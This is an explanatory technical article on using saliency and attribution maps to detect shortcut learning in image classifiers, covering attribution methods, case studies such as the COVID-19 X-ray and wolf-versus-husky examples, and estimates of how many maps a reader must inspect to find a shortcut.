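# Reading saliency maps to find a model's shortcuts, and how the maps mislead

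## Shortcuts, attribution maps and what it means for a model to rely on a feature

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each part of one input to a machine-learning model, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score that should reflect how much that part contributed to one of the model's outputs. Software usually overlays the scores on the input as a heatmap, with higher scores shown brighter. Developers increasingly use these maps to check whether a model gets its answers right by relying on something unrelated to the task.

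A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a neural network trained on them can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds, where the water behind a duck is a spurious feature. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the duck would be spurious.

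### Why test accuracy does not expose a shortcut

Developers normally judge a model on a test set, which is data they set aside at random before training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the test set has the same correlation as the training set. Suppose 95% of cow photographs show grass and 95% of photographs without a cow show none. A model that looks only for grass will be right about 95% of the time on both sets, so its accuracy won't distinguish it from a model that detects cows imperfectly.

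In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the shapes changed places, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on images of the same kind can show which of these rules a network has learned.

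In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center, and tested it on a third, in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on held-out images from its two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861 on the pooled test set. The hospital is easy to tell from the image because technicians place a metal token in the corner of the field of view, and its appearance varies by site. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting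 shortcuts in medical imaging, lists other artefacts that earlier studies found models relying on, including chest drains and rulers.

A drop in performance at an outside hospital suggests a shortcut but does not prove one, because patients and labelling habits also differ between hospitals, and Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from another source. Models trained on data from a single region also performed well on internal data and poorly on external data, so gathering data from one place does not remove the problem.

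### Correlated, encoded, relied on

People easily confuse three claims about a shortcut. The first is that hospital and pneumonia are correlated in the data, which holds before anybody trains a model. The second is that a model encodes the hospital, meaning that somebody could identify the hospital from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. The third is that a model relies on the hospital, meaning that its output changes when somebody adds or removes the hospital's marks and keeps everything else the same. The term "spurious reliance" refers to this third claim.

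Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This shows that a model can encode the hospital, but not whether a pneumonia model uses that information. They got better evidence of reliance by resampling patients to change how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the pneumonia model's AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

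A model can encode a feature without using it. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have two units, one that tracks a hospital tag and one that tracks cloudiness in the lung, and its output might multiply the tag unit by zero. Anyone could then read the tag perfectly from that layer, but pasting a tag onto the image wouldn't change the output.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found something close to this in real models. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, once on data where patients with and without the condition had similar ages and once on data with an age gap of about 11 years. They then compared models from the two groups that encoded age about equally well. Age estimates read out from the internal layer were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Performance varied by 1.6%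 per decade of life in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Uneven performance is an expected effect of relying on age, not reliance itself, but the comparison shows that we can't tell whether an encoding matters from its strength alone.

Research on language had reached the same conclusion using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) set up synthetic tasks that did not require a given property, and probes could still extract it with high accuracy. As *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes, extractability is necessary for use, because a model cannot use what its activations do not contain, but it is not sufficient. A more direct test is to delete the property from the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information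 Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites one such test, in which probing accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned reliance into a number, the spurious score. Take a shortcut c, such as a hospital tag, and the class j that it accompanies in the training data. Collect inputs that lack the shortcut and that the model does not assign to j. Add the shortcut to each one. The score is the share that switches:

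spurious score = P( prediction for x with c added is j | prediction for x is not j )

Suppose a model sorts hand radiographs by the patient's age group, and in training the tag appeared only on children before puberty. Someone takes 50 untagged radiographs and sets aside the 10 that the model already puts in the pre-puberty class. With the tag pasted on, 36 of the remaining 40 switch to pre-puberty, so the score is 36/40 = 0.90. For a second model, with the same 10 set aside, only 3 of the 40 switch, and the score is 3/40 = 0.075. If the 10 had been included and kept their prediction, the second model would have scored 13/50 = 0.26, even though the tag changed nothing on 10 of those 13 radiographs.

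Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 and "normal" if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they tried. They use the score as ground truth in experiments with planted shortcuts. However, the score counts only changes in the predicted class. If the tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 5% to 45% on every radiograph but another class is still more probable, the score is zero, even though the model's output depends on the tag.

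### How a map is made

Computing a spurious score requires already suspecting the tag and being able to add it, but an attribution map can be made without that suspicion. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an attribution method as a function that takes an input, a model and one of the model's outputs, and returns a score for each dimension of the input. The output is usually a class score, written f(x) below, which is the number a network computes for one class before it converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a pixel-level map of it has as many. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out most of the common methods in one notation.

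The gradient map asks how fast the class score rises when pixel i becomes slightly brighter:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A single backward pass through the network computes this number for every pixel. Many implementations show only its absolute value.

SmoothGrad makes N copies of the input, adds fresh random noise nₖ to each, and averages the gradients:

φᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ ∂f(x + nₖ)/∂xᵢ

Here too there is a variant that averages absolute values.

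Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline x′, often an all-black image that stands for the absence of any content. It blends the baseline into the input step by step, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 steps. All pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in class score between the input and the baseline.

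Grad-CAM uses the activations in a late layer of an image network. These form a stack of coarse grids, each marking where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it so that the total stays the same. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but also suppresses negative gradients as they pass back through the network's ReLU units, which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero on the forward pass.

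Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. LIME switches off many random combinations of parts, then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. The number of terms in the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so software usually estimates the score.

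### A map by hand

A model with two features is small enough to work through on paper. Let t be 1 if a radiograph carries a hospital tag and 0 if not, and let o be the cloudiness of the lung on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes two class scores and predicts the class with the higher one:

pneumonia = 4t + 2o − 1

healthy = 1 − t − 3o

A tagged radiograph with a nearly clear lung has t = 1 and o = 0.2. Its pneumonia score is 4 + 0.4 − 1 = 3.4 and its healthy score is 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6, so the model predicts pneumonia. Without the tag, the scores are −0.6 and 0.4 and the prediction changes to healthy, which shows that the model relies on the tag.

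The gradient of the pneumonia score is the pair of coefficients, 4 for the tag and 2 for the cloudiness. SmoothGrad gives the same pair, because noise does not change the slope of a straight line. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline, which gives 4 × 1 = 4 for the tag and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the cloudiness. In colour, this map shows a bright tag and a faint lung. The two values add up to 4.4, which is the score of 3.4 minus the baseline's score of −1.

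| Class score and input | Gradient (tag, cloudiness) | Integrated Gradients (tag, cloudiness) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag present | 4, 2 | 4, 0.4 |
| Pneumonia, tag absent | 4, 2 | 0, 0.4 |
| Healthy, tag present | −1, −3 | −1, −0.6 |

The maps differ between rows even though the model is the same. Removing the tag makes its Integrated Gradients score zero but leaves its gradient at 4. For the healthy class, the cloudiness has the largest gradient in magnitude, while Integrated Gradients still ranks the tag first. A map therefore has a definite meaning only when its input, output class and method are all specified.

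An attribution method includes its settings, such as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies its two features, f = x₁ · x₂, at the input (1, 1). This model is not linear, since the effect of each feature depends on the other. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. Both maps are correct for the baseline used.

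*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to look for shortcuts. In inspection by input (the paper's "data perspective"), people search the explanations of individual inputs, read singly or in groups. In inspection by internal feature (its "model perspective"), they search what the network's neurons or internal directions respond to.

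## How a shortcut is found by reading maps one input at a time

The simplest way to inspect by input is to read maps one after another until something looks wrong, guess which feature is responsible, and test the guess by changing the input. Adebayo and colleagues describe a typical case in which a hospital is about to deploy a network that detects knee arthritis in radiographs. The network relies on a hospital tag, and the engineer checking it does not know about the tag.

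### The procedure

The engineer first chooses radiographs, some of which need to carry the tag. In the two-feature model above, Integrated Gradients gave an absent tag a score of zero. The plain gradient gave it a nonzero score, but on a real image this would only mark a patch of empty background, where a reader has nothing to recognise. An engineer who has never heard of the tag can include it only by chance, but she is more likely to do so if she knows how the data was collected and draws images from every hospital, scanner and class. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a tool that gives developers an overview of a dataset before they train a model and suggests a subset to review by hand.

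She also has to choose which class to explain. People usually choose the class the model predicted, which works if the tag was strong enough to decide the prediction. If the tag raised the arthritis score but the model still predicted "healthy", a map for "healthy" may rank the tag low. This happened with the gradient in the two-feature model.

To confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to take inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and compute the map for the class that the shortcut accompanied in training. This guidance can only confirm an existing suspicion, since nobody can pick tagged images, or the tag's class, without having thought of the tag. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study, the maps did not help people who had no suspicion to begin with.

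Next she computes the map. Gradient methods require access to the network's internals, while occlusion and LIME need only its outputs. Her settings can also hide a shortcut. With an all-black baseline, for instance, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero because the pixel does not differ from the baseline, so the map would never highlight a black label.

She then compares the map with what an expert would look at. For arthritis, a radiologist would expect high scores around the joint. For photographs of objects, a box drawn around the object can stand in for the expert. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used such boxes to compute a ratio for each class:

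μ = (average score of pixels outside the box) / (average score of pixels inside it)

A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on the background. The measure is rough, since a box around a climbing aeroplane also contains a lot of sky. A high ratio is not necessarily a fault, because railway tracks, for example, are reasonable evidence of a train. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding that a feature is spurious takes domain expertise.

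One odd map may be due to noise or an unusual image, so the engineer looks for the same oddity in other maps. If it recurs, she has to put into words what the model might be responding to. The map only marks where that is in the image, so a bright corner could mean that the model responds to the tag's presence, its lettering, its brightness or the blank border around it. She needs a hypothesis about something she could add or remove, such as "the arthritis score rises when the tag is there".

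She can check with little effort whether the feature predicts the label in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one candidate feature, and tests whether they can separate COVID-19-positive from negative X-rays. The networks for image sharpness and contrast could do this in the public COVIDx dataset but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A positive result shows that a shortcut is available but doesn't show whether a given model relies on it.

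To find out whether a feature affects the model's output, a researcher adds or removes it, keeps the rest of the image the same and compares the outputs. The edit itself can also affect the model. Covering a tag with a grey square, for example, introduces a new object, so she also needs a control, such as the same square at random positions. The test is limited to features she can edit. Pasting in a tag takes seconds, but it is hard to change a patient's age in an X-ray.

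### Wolves and snow

The best-known example of a shortcut in a map is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, planted this shortcut by hand-picking 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if not, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

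"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two labeled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

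| Students (of 27) who | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| named snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The maps linked the "wolf" predictions to the snow, but the evidence that the classifier relied on it came from how Ribeiro and colleagues had built the training set and from the predictions on the 60 photographs. They did not report adding snow to a photograph or removing it, so this was not strictly an intervention, although the pattern of predictions leaves little doubt that the classifier relied on the snow.

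The experiment is weaker evidence about people than its results make it seem. Every student saw the same photographs twice, and no group saw them twice without maps, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. Twelve students had worked out that the model relied on snow from the predictions alone, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small. The task was also easy compared with the procedure above, because the shortcut was large and visible, it split the training data perfectly, and the ten photographs included both mistakes. The engineer with the knee radiographs has none of these advantages.

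### A copyright tag on horse photographs

Bach and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. They were comparing a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier, which summarises the small patches of an image in one long list of statistics, called a Fisher vector, and passes it to a linear classifier. On horses the two were almost equal, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues asked whether similar scores meant equally good features. They had a general suspicion that classifiers use context, such as the water around a boat, and wanted to measure how much.

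Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute maps for the class "horse". The network's high scores lay on the horse, but nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's score lay in the bottom left corner, where a careful look at the photograph turned up a copyright tag. The map alone would not have identified the tag, because the method spreads each patch's score evenly over all the pixels in the patch. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) also notes how coarse the maps of this kind of classifier are. To see whether the pattern recurred, Bach and colleagues averaged the maps over a random sample of horse photographs, and the same corner was bright in the average.

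They then removed the tag from a photograph. The Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. They also say that the Fisher vector classifier's predictions become considerably worse without the tag, but give no figures.

A changed map is weaker evidence than a changed score. A map can't highlight a tag that has been removed, so it would have changed somewhat even if the tag had mattered only a little. With exact relevance propagation, the pixel scores add up to the class score, so a reader could work out the tag's share from the map. Bach and colleagues gave up this property for the Fisher vector classifier because a variant without it produced better maps. They did test these maps by replacing image regions with random content, and the class score fell faster when they started with the highest-scoring regions than when they went in random order. This gives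 good reason to believe that the corner mattered to the classifier, but how much it mattered is still unknown.

For photographs of boats, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the water below the boat. Bach and colleagues predicted that the classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test this.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The most thorough of the three cases is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington. They suspected a shortcut before they made any maps, though they had not planted one. Images of the new disease were scarce, and earlier studies had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. In an article by the university's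 Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that research groups had released directions for building their models but not the trained models. He and his colleagues therefore built and audited a representative model and many variants of it. Their first training collection combined 312 COVID-positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific articles, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, none of them positive. A second collection came from the Valencia region of Spain.

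They began with the external test described earlier. Models trained on the first collection fell from an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on the Spanish ones, and models trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first collection. The gap did not narrow with simpler models, or with a stricter definition of a positive case in the Spanish data that required a radiologist to have noted signs of COVID-19 in the image. The test showed that something the models had learned did not carry over to other hospitals, but not what it was.

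DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with Expected Gradients, which repeats Integrated Gradients with many baselines and averages the results. The baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, so each map explains how an X-ray differs from typical negative ones. Some maps highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the models also used real signs of disease. Many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Others highlighted arrows from published figures, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. For one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look at the image edges, the diaphragm or the heart when they assess an X-ray for COVID-19.

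The team also generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would look if it belonged to the opposite class. They trained two image-generating networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse, and required that applying both in turn restore the original. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the image borders.

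These networks learn from the two sets of X-rays without the classifiers, so their changes are evidence of correlations in the data, not of what the classifiers rely on. To test that reliance, DeGrave and colleagues gave the generated images to the classifiers, which usually assigned them to the opposite class. The classifiers evidently used something the networks had changed, but it could have been the lungs, the markers or both, because the networks had changed them together.

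The team settled whether the model relied on two of the features by editing each one by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images. As a control for each edit, they made 1,000 edits of the same size with random patches. The table gives the model's output in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has COVID-19. The last column follows from the p-values they report.

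| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Random edits with a larger effect (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 |

In the second row, a few letters raised the odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost even. This is direct evidence that the model relies on the marker, although it comes from a single pair of X-rays. None of the three edits changes the predicted class when the cut-off is at even odds, so a spurious score would not have detected any of them.

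The audit also showed that a shortcut can raise a model's score on an external test if it works in both collections. Positioning differed between positive and negative patients in similar ways in both, and models could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals. Even the AUC of 0.76 may therefore be partly due to shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but this is a judgement, because they did not measure how much the transferable shortcuts contributed.

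*Automatic COVID-19 Diagnosis Based on Chest Radiography and Deep Learning* (2021) found the same two signs of a shortcut in other COVID-19 models. The saliency maps rarely highlighted areas inside the lungs, and on a different dataset the models' precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, was between 0.10 and 0.61.

Some of the maps in the University of Washington audit would have reassured a radiologist. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many images.

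## How many maps have to be read, and what that costs

The number of maps a reader needs to read depends mainly on how common the shortcut is and how easily she notices it. She can use both in a short calculation to estimate that number.

### The sampling calculation

Suppose a share p of the radiographs carries a hospital tag, and the engineer notices the tag with probability d when she reads the map of a tagged radiograph. A map chosen at random then gives her a sighting with probability pd. If she reads n maps and treats each as an independent draw, the chance that none of them gives a sighting is (1 − pd)ⁿ, so

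P(at least one sighting) = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pd) ≈ 3 / (pd)

The approximation holds for small pd, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − pd) is about −pd. If 2% of the radiographs have a tag and the engineer notices half of the tags in the maps she reads, pd is 0.01 and she needs to read 299 maps.

A single sighting is not enough if she wants to see the oddity recur. For a 95% chance of at least three sightings, the chances of zero, one and two sightings must add up to no more than 5%. With q = pd, the condition is

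(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻² ≤ 0.05

This roughly doubles the number of maps.

| pd | Maps for a 95% chance of one sighting | Maps for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 299 | about 630 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 6,300 |

The copyright tag on the horse photographs belongs in the first row. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports that the tag appears in about 20% of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, so a reader who always noticed it would need only 14 maps of horses.

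The probability d is the chance that the map marks the tag clearly and the reader sees that something is wrong. Whether the map marks the tag clearly depends on how strongly the model relies on the tag, which depends on how common the tag was in training. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the share of watermarked zebra photographs between networks, then computed maps for test images that all had a watermark. The averaged maps clearly showed the watermark's influence only when at least 15% of the zebra photographs in training had one.

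Finding a rare shortcut can therefore mean reading many maps, because few images contain it and the maps of those images may mark it only faintly. A model that relies on a feature only weakly is also less likely to fail because of it. The watermark became visible in the averaged maps before it had much effect on accuracy, which stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebras had a watermark.

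### False suspicions

The calculation so far counts only real sightings. Some maps will also look suspicious without showing a real shortcut, for example because of noise in the gradient. If we assume this happens on 5% of maps, then at pd = 0.01 the engineer gets about 15 false suspicions and 3 true sightings from her 299 maps. At pd = 0.001, she gets about 150 false suspicions and still only 3 true sightings from her 2,995 maps. A later section covers experiments that used planted shortcuts to measure false alarms.

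Reading more maps doesn't improve this ratio, because both numbers grow at the same rate. But the true sightings all concern the same feature, which can help the engineer spot it. If the 15 false suspicions fall on 15 different things, three highlighted tags will stand out. If the attribution method tends to highlight sharp edges or lettering whatever the model does, the false suspicions will recur too, and she can separate them from the real one only by editing images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the researchers pasted the tag from the horse photographs onto a picture of a sports car, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The engineer would have to make a similar edit for every candidate on her list.

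Software that picks out suspicious maps still leaves a person with a lot to check. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, compared each image's Grad-CAM map with a second map meant to show the features that belong to the class, and flagged images where the two differed strongly. They flagged roughly 35% to 40% of each test set, which would be 4,200 to 4,800 images in the set that had 12,000 AI-generated test images. A person doesn't have to judge each one separately, because many repeated a few associations and the program can retrieve similar images once someone has confirmed a case. Dammu and Shah did not measure what share of the flags people would confirm, and left that to future work.

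### How long it takes to read a map

Researchers who work on shortcuts agree that reading maps by hand is too slow for large datasets. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* calls it laborious and costly. Hinns and Martens and Dammu and Shah call it infeasible, and Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, say much the same about examining every image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that not every input contains the shortcut a model relies on, so some maps look fine, and a person who knows nothing about the shortcut has to read many before ruling it out. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and most come from papers that offer a tool to reduce the work.

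Few studies have measured how long people take to read saliency maps. The times below come from user studies with other purposes, none of which timed an expert searching a model for an unknown shortcut.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), participants judged 60 saliency maps. They received $10 for a session of about an hour, including the instructions and a short qualification test, which is no more than a minute and about 17 cents per map.

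In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Workers who received maps studied 15 images with maps, then predicted the model's answer for 21 images without them. If they spent the whole time on the images, they spent 8 to 13 seconds on each.

The map may add little to the time people spend on an image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that participants took no longer with heatmaps than without any explanation. They took 70% longer with a display that showed several explanations of each image and the effect of removing parts of the image. Viewing times can be much shorter if the viewer knows what to look for. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes a test in which viewers see explanations of a facial-expression classifier for between 33 and 500 milliseconds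 and try to work out which expression the classifier predicted. The engineer's task is slower because she doesn't know what she is looking for and has to compare each map with the image underneath.

The table below estimates how many hours of reading it takes to see a shortcut once, based on the number of maps required. It assumes 30 seconds per map, which is between the two estimates from the longer studies.

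| pd | Maps per class | Time for one class | Time for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 7 minutes | about 117 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2.5 hours | about 2,500 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 25 hours | about 25,000 hours |

Reading the number of maps in the middle row would take an afternoon for a single medical diagnosis. For a model with 1,000 classes, such as the standard ImageNet classifiers, it would mean reading 299,000 maps, which would take more than a year of full-time work. This would cost about $25,000 at $10 an hour, or about $374,000 at an assumed specialist rate of $150 an hour. Spending ten seconds on each map would cut the time and cost to a third, and spending a full minute would double them. These estimates exclude the time needed to follow up false suspicions.

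Sampling maps from all the classes together doesn't reduce the number that have to be read. If only one class in 1,000 has a shortcut, and pd is 0.01 within that class, it is 0.00001 in a random draw from all classes, which again requires about 300,000 maps. If each of the 1,000 classes had its own shortcut, a reader of 299 maps per class should still expect to miss about 50 shortcuts. She would need about 980 maps per class for a 95% chance of missing none.

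### More methods or better readers

An engineer who distrusts one attribution method might run several on every image. Six methods would turn 299 maps into 1,794. The extra maps raise only d, because no method can show a tag on a radiograph that doesn't have one.

Suppose 2% of radiographs have the tag, and each of two methods reveals it half the time, independently of the other. Reading both maps raises d from 0.5 to 0.75 and pd from 0.01 to 0.015. The engineer now needs 199 radiographs and therefore 398 maps, compared with 299 maps if she had used one method on new radiographs throughout. A second method is worth adding mainly when the first cannot show the kind of feature she is looking for, as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline cannot show a black label.

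The choice of method also matters. Colin and colleagues repeated the wolf-versus-husky task with a similarly biased classifier. Of the six methods they tried, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad made people significantly better at predicting the classifier's answers than people who had seen no maps. On a second task, identifying leaves, the three that helped were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of feature she is looking for can't tell in advance which of these lists applies.

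Expert readers cost more per hour but may need fewer maps. If the tag is on 4% of radiographs and a lay reader notices it a quarter of the time, she needs 299 maps. A radiologist who notices it three-quarters of the time needs 99, so if both read at the same speed, he is worth up to three times her hourly pay. If the shortcut looks so ordinary to a lay reader that she never notices it (d = 0), she won't find it however many maps she reads. In the COVID-19 audit, some maps highlighted the diaphragm, which would look odd only to someone who knows how radiologists assess such an X-ray.

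### Choosing which images to read

The easiest way to reduce the number of maps is to sample images from each group in the data instead of at random. Suppose ten hospitals supplied the radiographs, and one that tags every image contributed only 1% of them. An engineer who never overlooks a tag would need about 630 random maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least three tags. If she instead takes three radiographs from each hospital, she needs only 30 maps and is certain to see three tags. This method requires only a record of where each image came from, but it works only for shortcuts that follow the grouping she has chosen.

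Without such records, she can use the model's own outputs. Misclassified images are an obvious place to start, because a shortcut is easier to notice when it leads to the wrong answer. Both experiments with wolves and huskies included many misclassified images: two of the ten photographs in the original study, and half of the images that Colin and colleagues showed.

How much this helps depends on how many of the errors the shortcut causes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 radiographs have a tag, and the model classifies all 200 as arthritis. If only 180 of them show arthritis, the model gets the other 20 wrong. If it also gets 4% of the 9,800 untagged radiographs wrong, it makes 412 errors in total, and 20 of them, or 4.9%, have a tag. The tag is then more than twice as common among the errors as in the whole set, so with d = 0.5, the engineer needs 122 maps instead of 299.

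But if all 200 tagged radiographs had shown arthritis, the model would have classified every one of them correctly, and she could have read the map for every error without seeing a tag. This is a serious limitation, because the correlation may well be perfect in data collected the same way as the training set. Dammu and Shah note a similar weakness in their own method, which works better when the dataset contains enough errors caused by the shortcut.

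She should therefore also read images that the model classifies correctly and with high confidence. Suppose 150 of the 200 tagged radiographs are among the 1,000 with the highest arthritis scores. An image drawn at random from those 1,000 has a 15% chance of being tagged, so with d = 0.5 she needs only 39 maps. This works even if the tag always appears with arthritis. It fails for a shortcut that changes the prediction only in borderline cases, because those don't get the highest scores. Xuan and colleagues' system lists accuracy and confidence for groups of similar images to help users decide which groups to open. They treat high accuracy with maps that highlight the wrong region as a possible sign of bias, and low accuracy with sensible maps as a possible sign of wrong labels.

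### What it means to find nothing

If the engineer reads n random maps and sees nothing suspicious, she can turn the calculation around. With 95% confidence,

pd < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is 1% after 299 maps and about 3% after 100. Hinns and Martens used 100 images per class in one of their analyses. A person who read 100 maps would have a 63% chance of at least one sighting when pd is 0.01.

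This bounds the product pd, but the engineer wants to know p. Dividing by d gives p < 0.01/d after 299 maps. If she would notice the shortcut every time, it is on fewer than 1% of the images. If she would notice it one time in ten, the bound is 10%, and if she would never notice it, there is no bound. She can't measure d for a shortcut she doesn't know about. At best she can plant a few artefacts, count how often she notices them, and hope that the unknown shortcut is about as conspicuous.

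The bound also applies only to the set of images she sampled from, so 299 clean maps from one hospital don't rule out a shortcut that is common at another. Searching through misclassified or high-confidence images may find a shortcut sooner, but finding none puts no bound on how common shortcuts are in the rest of the data.

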